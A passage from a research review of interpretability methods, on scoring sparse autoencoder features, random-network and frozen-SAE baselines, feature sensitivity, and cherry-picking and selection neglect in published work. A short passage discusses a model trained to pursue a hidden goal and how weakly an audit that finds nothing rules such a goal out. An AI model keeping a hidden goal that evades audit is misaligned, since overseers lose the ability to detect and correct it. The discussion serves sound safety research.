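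Scoring on a mix of top examples and random passages can also give a high score to a description that predicts very little. In preliminary experiments on one layer of Pythia-70M, Cunningham's group found that SAE features scored no better on the mixed test than the individual axes of the model's activity, although they scored better on the top examples alone and on the random passages alone. Some axes stayed highly active throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. A description like "numeric values" was enough to separate those passages from random ones, even if it could not predict which tokens within a passage had the highest activations.

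A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of the test tokens come from top passages and half from random ones, and that the average activation is higher by $m$ in the top passages. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of activations among the top tokens and the random tokens. A model that predicts one constant for all top passages and a lower constant for all random ones achieves a correlation of

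$$r = \frac{m/2}{\sqrt{m^2/4 + (s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

For an axis with $m = 4$, $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the correlation is 0.78. A sparse feature with an activation of 10 on one in ten tokens of its top passages and zero everywhere else has $m = 1$, $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 0$, and the same crude prediction gives a correlation of only 0.23. Scoring the two kinds of passage separately removes this advantage.

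Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless use the mixed score in their published comparison, which covers 150 features per method. SAE features scored far better than random directions and other baselines in the early layers, but had almost no advantage in the last. The paper also lists the first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. Their scores were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. Because these features were not selected for clarity, they are more informative about the dictionary than five clear cases would be.

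Bricken and colleagues made the test harder by including snippets where the feature's top tokens appear in other contexts. If a feature responds to "the" only in texts about machine learning, the description "the word 'the'" will fail on those snippets. They also tried weighting the snippets to match ordinary text, where a given feature is inactive on almost every token, and many features then scored close to zero.

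Much of that drop occurs because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its description correctly identifies 90% of active tokens but wrongly predicts activity on 1% of inactive ones. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens would show only that the description is right 94.5% of the time. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the description would correctly identify 90 active tokens and wrongly flag about 10,000 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of its positive predictions would be correct.

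Paulo and colleagues divided activations into ten groups of equal number, so their test represents typical activations better than one that uses evenly spaced intervals. Descriptions written from top examples alone were better than those written from the whole range at ruling out text that left the feature inactive, but they missed more of the text that activated it weakly. A test on top examples would not have shown this difference. Some of the descriptions written from the whole range were too broad to be useful.

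Fuzzing scores also agreed reasonably well with people's judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 81 features. But a low score does not always mean a feature is obscure. One feature in Gemma 2 9B has no simple pattern in the text that activates it, yet it makes the model produce words about reputation, an effect that a test based only on activating text misses.

### Scores for a model with shuffled weights

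Good scores on a fair sample of text would show that a dictionary's features are easy to describe, but not that the network learned them. Text has patterns of its own, as the random directions in BERT demonstrated. Bricken and colleagues therefore shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but destroys the arrangement that training produced.

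Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a period. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

By contrast, the median automated activation score was higher for the shuffled model's features than for the trained model's. A feature that responds to one token wherever it appears is trivial to describe, and the shuffled model had more such features. To separate out these features, the researchers classed a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about the same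 as polysemantic neurons.

Tests of a feature's effect on the output separated the models much more clearly. Claude read a description of a feature and judged whether the feature should make a particular token more likely, with half of the tokens chosen at random. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features, 53% for its neurons and 50% for the shuffled model's features, which is no better than guessing. Jermyn's rubric also favored the trained model, partly because sensible output tokens earned points.

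### Random transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters

In a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Heap and colleagues applied this kind of control to much larger networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | They used the model's weights from before any training |
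| Fully randomized | They replaced every weight with random numbers matching the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Randomized except embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector |

The team trained SAEs on several layers of each version and drew 100 random features from every SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged the fuzzing tests. The score was the probability that Llama rated a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

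In many settings, features from the untrained and randomized models scored about as well as those from the trained model. The scores overlapped for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, while the gap was wider for the smallest models. Only the noise control stayed near 0.5, which suggests that the SAEs were finding traces of the input words in the random networks. A random network still receives the same vector every time "small" appears, so some trace of that word can survive through the layers, whereas the noise control gives the word no consistent vector. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random layers can make activity look sparser than their input, but they did not determine which mechanism matters more.

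The paper prints a few randomly chosen features from each version. In the fully randomized model, one feature's top examples all contained "Stark", as in Tony Stark, Starkville and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. Llama described the feature as "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Printing the examples beside the label helps readers check the labeler, because they can easily see the shared word. The trained model also had simple features, including one that activated on "Security" in all its top examples.

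To measure this simplicity, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ across its top examples, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is zero when all the activation falls on one token. In the trained models, the average spread increased in later layers. In the randomized models it did not, and features with a wider spread tended to have worse scores. Only the trained model had features that combined a wide spread with a good score, and those are the best candidates for something the network learned.

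An average score can hide this difference. Suppose single-token features score 0.9 in both models, while other features score 0.7 in the trained model and 0.5 in the random one. If single-token features make up 25% of the trained model's dictionary and 62.5% of the random model's, both dictionaries average 0.75. Reporting the two kinds of feature separately would show the gap.

Heap and colleagues cite the one-layer study as finding that automated scores effectively distinguished random from trained models. But that study's appendix reports a higher median activation score for the shuffled model than for the trained one, so the two studies agree better than the citation implies. Both found that random networks produce many simple features and that descriptions of what activates a feature can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In the one-layer study, the tests that distinguished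 the two networks were based on the output or on human judgment.

The larger study covers one family of models and mainly one dataset, and it repeated the measurements with different random seeds only for the smallest model. Its result concerns the average interpretability score, and the researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains. The average score also stayed similar when they used a much smaller SAE on the one-billion-parameter model, even though that SAE reconstructed the model's activity clearly less well.

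### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. The researchers froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

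The comparison used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The probing test measures how well the single most relevant feature classifies texts by a concept such as sentiment or language. The editing test swaps feature activations to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The table shows results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time.

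| Version of the SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while the fully trained SAE scores 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. This makes the baselines look somewhat better than they are, because the best probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the best editing result from the decoder that could move. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and designs in the main tables, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training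 runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

The scores also need to be compared with what a useless SAE would get. Guessing gives 0.5 on the interpretability and probing tests. After the same correction as for the image experiments, the baselines keep about 93% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on interpretability and 86% on probing. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, editing scores barely differed between a working SAE and a broken one. One version with a frozen decoder reconstructed none of the variance and probed at chance in all three training runs, but it still averaged 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained version.

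The word "random" also needs care. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $\mathbf{r}$ can have the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$, including one that training found. Its similarity to $\mathbf{u}$ is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The constrained decoder can therefore still learn a great deal. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to $\mathbf{u}$ to 0.31, but lowered probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the freedom to move is probably not the whole explanation.

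For interpretability, it matters more that the encoder could learn freely in both decoder baselines, because the encoder determines which text activates a feature and the automated score measures only that. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and there the score did distinguish learned features from random ones. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The scoring task was fairly easy. For each of 200 randomly chosen live features, GPT-4o-mini had to distinguish 50 passages that activated the feature, at various strengths, from 50 random passages that did not.

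These baselines cannot show whether a trained SAE finds the features a model uses, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all very common ones, while TopK recovered 43%.

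A high reconstruction score and a low recovery rate are compatible because common features account for so much of the activity. The frequencies were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common 8% of features produced a share of all activations equal to

$$1 - 10^{-0.08 \times 4.3} \approx 55\%$$

An SAE that found only these would account for more than half of the activations while missing 92% of the features. The artificial task may also be harder than the real one, since about 20 features were active in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But it was possible, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. On real activity, TopK's frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

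Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new design and comparing their scores on each measure. A score of 0.90 would mean more if the frozen baselines reached only 0.6.

### When the concept appears and the feature stays inactive

Randomly chosen passages that leave a feature inactive are also a weak test of its sensitivity, because few of them contain the concept named in its description. For example, if a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad but fits all the activating examples, and random passages would rarely expose the mistake. EleutherAI criticized its own scoring methods for this and suggested using closer counterexamples.

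Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a feature's sensitivity by giving GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated the feature, ten of them top examples, and asking it to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity was the share of the new snippets that activated the feature. They left out feature descriptions so that a bad description could not make a good feature look insensitive.

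The paper started with 10,000 features drawn at random from a dictionary of about one million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 passed its filters. Most of these were sensitive. Among the 1,347 with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 features (6%) responded to no more than half of the new snippets, and 23 (2%) to no more than a fifth. These are a small minority of the features tested, though the paper describes them as "many interpretable features".

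Some of the 82 could be due to noise, since each feature was tested on only ten snippets. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would still respond to five or fewer snippets by chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23 worst cases, since only about 0.1 would be expected under the same assumption.

To check whether the new snippets resembled the old ones, the researchers also ran a blind test in which people compared 62 snippets that had failed to activate a feature with examples that did. They rated 79% of the snippets as indistinguishable from the activating examples, close to the 83% for genuine activating text. This rules out careless writing by the language model as the main cause of the failures. But the model and the raters inferred the concept from the same few examples, so both may have overlooked a narrower concept that the feature responds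 to reliably.

The result covers about a fifth of the sampled features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The remaining features are relatively common and need little context, so the figures don't measure how sensitive rare or context-dependent features are.

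Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with one million. The comparison is imperfect because the filters removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, but the researchers saw the same trend across seven SAE designs. Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries get higher automated interpretability scores. Choosing a dictionary by those scores could therefore favor features that are easier to label but activate on less of the text their labels describe.

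## How often the practices are used and how readers respond to selection

Most of the studies described so far set out to test how typical their features or units were, so they are a poor guide to what interpretability papers usually do. There appears to be no published count of how many papers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies units, features and circuits, draw features at random, rate them blind or show weak activations. The only evidence available is expert opinion and counts of related things.

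Experts have criticized how the field selects examples. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that existing work often reports results on carefully selected examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics, which measure how many cases a finding applies to. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues list cherry-picking as a pitfall and write that the field has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments. Both papers offer informed impressions, but these are not independent, because Fazl Barez is an author of both.

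### Counts of related practices

The nearest count within the field comes from *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which covers claims that one part of a network causes a behaviour. Lin and Liu checked whether papers making such claims also stated the assumptions behind them. None of the 10 papers in their first audit or the 30 in their second had a section on those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that their results do not estimate how common the problem is. In a random sample of 30, a count of zero would have put the true share of papers with such a section below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

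Their second audit also suggests how hard it would be to count random samples. Two people coded each paper from its title, abstract and publication details. They agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.26 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 42% of cases. A further problem with counting random feature samples is that an abstract may not mention how the features were chosen, so someone would have to read the full papers, including the appendices.

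A paper can also do well on one kind of disclosure and badly on another. Anthropic's one-layer study used all four of the practices that show whether examples are typical, but the first audit found that it neither stated its causal assumptions nor tested whether its causal claims could fail.

Better counts exist for explainable AI, a broader field that also covers explanations of individual decisions. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked. Another 58% used some quantitative evaluation, and 22% (about 69 papers) ran a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the area where the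 method would be used.

The share of papers relying only on anecdotes fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed around 20%. The reviewers read only the main text, so they would have missed any evaluation that appeared only in an appendix.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI in the Scopus database, then used a second search to narrow these to 253 whose titles or abstracts suggested that people had evaluated the method. They read those 253 and found tests with people in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

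The 0.7% figure is best read as a minimum. The second search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". The list does not include "study", so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" would not match. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But Nauta and colleagues found a share of 22% by reading papers, which is about 31 times as high as 0.7%. The gap probably comes partly from the search terms and partly from real differences between the two collections. Nauta and colleagues covered new methods at leading conferences, while Suh and colleagues included a far wider range of work.

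The two counts show that, even at leading conferences, a substantial minority of papers presented an explanation method supported only by examples. Neither count directly measures how the examples were selected, since a paper could rely entirely on randomly drawn examples or run a large user study on hand-picked ones.

### Fifteen studies compared

The table below compares 15 interpretability studies on the four practices and two others. A control condition is something that should score lower if the method works, such as neurons or random sentences. A hit rate is the share of features, units or prompts that the researchers could make sense of. A dash means the practice was not part of the study's main evidence about how typical its examples were.

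| Study | Random sample | Blind rating | Activation range | Public browser | Control condition | Stated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | — | — | For curve detectors | Yes | — | — |
| Borowski and colleagues, 2020 | 36 of 45 units | Prediction task | — | — | No reference images | Accuracy only |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Separate analysis | — | Random directions and sentences | 80% |
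| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | One neuron | — | Ordinary models | 42% to about 60%, by model size |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neurons | Median score only |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023 | Yes | Prediction task | Partly | — | — | Accuracy only |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | For some results | — | Yes | Partly | Neurons | — |
| Kissane and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | — | 80% in GPT-2 Small |
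| Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | — | Later, on Neuronpedia | — | 82% |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 (Gated) | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | Average difference only |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 (JumpReLU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — | Share of each answer |
| Marks and colleagues, 2024 | For comparison | — | — | — | Neurons | Average rating only |
| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | — | — | — | Interactive graphs | — | About a quarter of prompts |
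| Mendoza-Smith, 2026 | Yes | By language models | — | — | A much smaller SAE | 84–100% given a label |
| Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* | Of stories only | — | — | — | Unsteered activities | — |

Most of these studies are here because they used or tested the practices, so they are not a representative sample of the field. Counting the entries in a column would greatly exaggerate how common each practice is.

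Even in this favourable selection, only the one-layer study used all four practices. Seven used blind ratings, but only two of those, the one-layer and JumpReLU studies, had raters judge examples from the whole activation range.

The hit rates cannot be ranked, because each depends on the researchers' own standard for success. GPT-2 Small and BERT both have a rate of 80%, for example, but counting as a success required a much more consistent pattern for GPT-2 Small.

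### Case studies from 2025 and 2026

Most of the studies with no random sample of features or units examine the mechanism behind a particular behaviour, and a uniform draw from a dictionary would rarely include the features involved. These studies can still report how they chose the behaviour and how often the explanation worked.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a rough success rate for its method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the rate as difficult to quantify and don't define "satisfying". Because they chose which prompts to try, the estimate may not hold for prompts drawn from ordinary use. They also say that even their success cases capture only a small fraction of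 the model's mechanisms.

The team also named and grouped the features in each graph before measuring what happened when it altered them, so the results could not influence the labels. For some displayed outputs, it reports how often the model produced something similar. In one transcript, a model trained to pursue a hidden goal was asked about law schools and ended its answer with advice to call the emergency services. In 50 repeated runs from the same point, 42% of the answers gave that advice and 56% urged the user to vote, so the printed answer was common but not the most frequent kind. These figures don't show how often the mechanism in the graph was responsible for the behaviour.

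A hit rate is particularly useful when someone wants to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. Suppose that a model has a dangerous hidden goal with probability $p$, and that an audit would find the goal, if it exists, with probability $d$. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 10% and $d$ at 25%, the result is 7.7%, so the audit has provided little reassurance. If $d$ were 90%, the probability would fall to 1.1%. A low share of prompts that yield insight is a reason to expect a low chance of detecting a hidden goal, although the two are not the same. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that if their present methods found no problems, that would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. A reader who saw only the successful graphs could not judge how weak that evidence is.

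A later paper in the same Anthropic series uses a different kind of selection. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and derived a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity for each. Every word received a direction, whether or not the direction turned out to be clear, so the list provides a denominator that a search through a dictionary of features lacks. The paper still selects the text it displays, showing the passages that most strongly activated some of these directions.

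The team used random samples to check the stories from which it derived the emotion directions. Claude had written 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, or 205,200 in all. The researchers read ten random stories for each of 30 emotions and printed random samples for selected emotions in an appendix. If all 300 stories they read had expressed the right emotion, the error rate for those 30 emotions would probably be below about 1%. The check is weaker evidence about the other 141 emotions. It tested whether the stories were suitable, and cannot show whether the resulting directions respond only to emotion in other text.

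The paper's most striking result comes from a deliberately varied set of 35 emotion directions. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into a score for each activity. They then steered the model with each direction on half of the activities and left the other half as a control group. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. Across the 35 directions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how closely each emotion had tracked the model's preferences beforehand.

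The researchers had chosen the 35 to cover emotions with both positive and negative links to those preferences. This is a sensible way to test for a trend, but a set chosen for its spread tends to produce a higher correlation than a random one. If the trend is a straight line with constant scatter, multiplying the spread by $k$ changes a correlation $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2r^2}}$$

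If a random set of emotions had half the spread, the same trend would give a correlation of about 0.63, so the causal effect would look less dominant even though it was just as real.

### Labour, page limits and venue rules

Researchers often mention the expense of human evaluation. Barez and colleagues, for example, call studies with people time-consuming, expensive and subjective. Checking a whole study is slow. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), experts took an average of 2.2 hours per task to reproduce interpretability projects and test whether the findings generalized, and often more than 3.35 hours when people had written the code.

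A basic random sample takes far less work. At the SoLU raters' slower pace of two minutes per feature, one person could judge 30 random features in an hour, which is little effort compared with training a sparse autoencoder. Labour is a better explanation for the lack of second raters, blind comparisons and samples large enough to distinguish between similar designs.

Page limits also explain less than they might seem to about why papers leave out random samples. Kissane and colleagues fitted the random-sample hit rates for all 14 of their sparse autoencoders into one column of a table and put the confidence intervals in an appendix. Their main text still had room for a case study, which answered a different question. It examined a feature that predicts the word "board" when an earlier passage suggests it. They chose this feature from hundreds of similar ones and tested it for specificity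 and sensitivity. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the expected pattern occurred and the feature was inactive, and they checked each one by hand.

Length limits probably affect which evidence people notice. An author can put 30 random features in an appendix, but readers are more likely to see the gallery in the main text. Anthropic publishes its longest interpretability papers on its own website, where no conference limit applies, but they also open with selected examples.

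Methods that produce case studies present a real difficulty, because there may be no dictionary to sample from. The natural alternative is to sample inputs. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of coverage for this purpose. If $S$ is a proposed mechanism, $B$ is a set of prompts that show the behaviour, and $s(S,x)$ is the change in the model's performance on prompt $x$ when researchers disable the mechanism, then

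$$\text{Coverage}(S,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\big[\mathbb{1}(|s(S,x)| \ge \tau)\big]$$

Coverage is the share of prompts on which disabling the mechanism has at least a minimum effect $\tau$. Suppose disabling a mechanism lowers performance by 10 points on average. The drop might be 10 points on every prompt, or 50 points on a fifth of them and nothing on the rest. With $\tau$ at 5 points, coverage would be 100% in the first case and 20% in the second. A paper that displayed one successful prompt could look the same in both cases. But coverage is informative only if the set of prompts is fair, and authors can still choose a narrow set on which the mechanism works.

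No major conference appears to require a random sample of features or a statement of how authors chose their examples. A conference could add such requirements to a submission checklist like the one used by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. According to the instructions reproduced in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that lacks a completed checklist. Reviewers use the answers in their evaluations, and the checklist doesn't count towards the page limit.

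The checklist's questions are general ones about machine learning experiments. Two that appear in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) are whether a paper gives training and test details, such as data splits and settings, and whether it reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. The second question demands more of papers that measure how typical their examples are, because a hit rate should come with a margin of error, while a gallery contains no statistic that would need one.

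The same paper's answers show that such questions can be an awkward fit for interpretability work. It marked the question about experimental details as not applicable, explaining that it had trained no model. The guidelines reserve that answer for papers without experiments, but the paper said in its answer to the other question that it reported statistical results with standard errors.

Proposals for more specific rules are still at an early stage. To address cherry-picking, Lan and colleagues suggest that authors evaluate their methods on random or complete portions of the data and report negative cases. They also propose an online platform where researchers would post replications and failures and gradually agree on guidelines. They do not want a rigid standard, partly because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Barez and colleagues recommend an evaluation protocol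 that asks authors to report unfavourable results and compare their chosen components with random ones, but not to show readers a random sample of features.

### Whether an outsider can detect selection

Research on a different kind of explanation suggests that, when venues do not require disclosure, readers will find it very difficult to recognize a selected set of examples themselves. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies statements of what a person would have to change to get a different decision from a model. Many such statements can be true at once, so a lender could choose one that hides something embarrassing.

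In one of their constructed examples, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would have approved a man earning €28,000, or a woman a year older earning €26,000 in a permanent job. If the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it should report the first of these, which changes two facts instead of three and reveals the role of gender. But the lender could look at both explanations first and then announce a different rule, such as the shortest distance after rescaling each fact. It would then report the second explanation, which leaves gender out, because its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first. Both rules are reasonable, so someone who sees only the announced rule has no grounds for complaint.

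Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect selection statistically. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure had difficulty distinguishing cherry-picked explanations from others, because measured quality varied more among valid explanations than it changed with selection. The researchers recommend setting the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect selection afterwards. Their tests involved no human readers or neural network features, but an author who picks features can likewise choose among many plausible definitions of a "good" one.

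Even when a feature is drawn at random, an author can still select by generating several descriptions of it and printing the best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports on one feature from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Apertus-8B. Its automated description changed each time the researchers drew new examples, from "Biographical information, often including names" to "Specific names, places, or technical terms". On one measure, the five descriptions scored between −0.47 and 0.53, with an average of about 0.05. The description that scored highest on that measure scored lowest on another, which tests whether a description helps to identify text that activates the feature.

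### Whether a warning is enough

Some authors tell readers about selection. The one-layer study, for example, calls its detailed examples cherry-picked. Others give a more general warning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like preliminary thoughts that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, which indicates how finished the work is but not how the authors chose their examples.

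Research on selection neglect, the tendency to treat selected evidence as if it were a fair sample, gives reason to doubt that warnings are enough. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) reports an analysis of real advertisements and two experiments. Investment companies tended to advertise their better-performing funds, and investors responded to the advertised results as if nobody had selected them.

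A simple calculation shows what those investors were overlooking. Suppose that no fund manager has any skill, so that each fund has an even chance of beating the typical fund in any year. The probability that at least one of a company's $n$ funds does so five years in a row is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{32}\right)^n$$

The chance that at least one fund achieves the advertised record by luck is about 6% for a company with two funds and about 80% for a company with 50. The advertisement would be fairly impressive from the small company but almost worthless from the large one, so a reader needs to know how many funds the company had to choose from. The same problem arises when a paper presents a striking feature from a dictionary of millions.

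Enke (2020) examined the reasoning behind the mistake in *What You See Is All There Is*. Participants estimated the unknown average of a set of numbers, but a selection rule determined which of the numbers they saw. A substantial share averaged only the visible numbers, and for many, the missing ones did not seem to come to mind at all. The mistake was more common when the problem required more complicated calculations.

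Suppose the numbers 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150 are equally likely, and a rule hides everything below 100. Someone sees 110, 130 and 150, which average 130, and knows that three other numbers are hidden. Each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so their expected average is 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six is 100. Ignoring the hidden numbers makes the estimate 30 too high. The correction is easy for a person who remembers to account for the hidden numbers and knows how many there are, but a note with only the words "selected examples" doesn't include that count.

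No published experiment appears to have tested selection neglect in readers of interpretability papers, so applying these results to them is an inference. These readers may do better than the participants in Enke's experiment, since many are researchers who know how easy it is to find a clear feature, and critics such as Casper have objected to selection in print. But correcting for selection is harder in interpretability papers than in the experiment, because readers rarely know how many features the researchers looked at and have no simple rule for inferring what the missing ones were like.

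A hit rate gives readers more information than a warning that the examples are selected successes, which doesn't indicate how far they should lower their estimate of how often a method works. If a paper reports that 40 prompts were tried and 10 were understood, readers can estimate a success rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. They may not use the number, though, since they may remember a vivid example longer than a percentage.

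Researchers could test this directly with a dictionary whose share of interpretable features they had already estimated from a large random sample. They would show one group of readers a gallery of clear features, a second group the same gallery with a note that the authors had selected the examples, and a third the same gallery with the hit rate. Each reader would then estimate what share of the whole dictionary is interpretable. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups.
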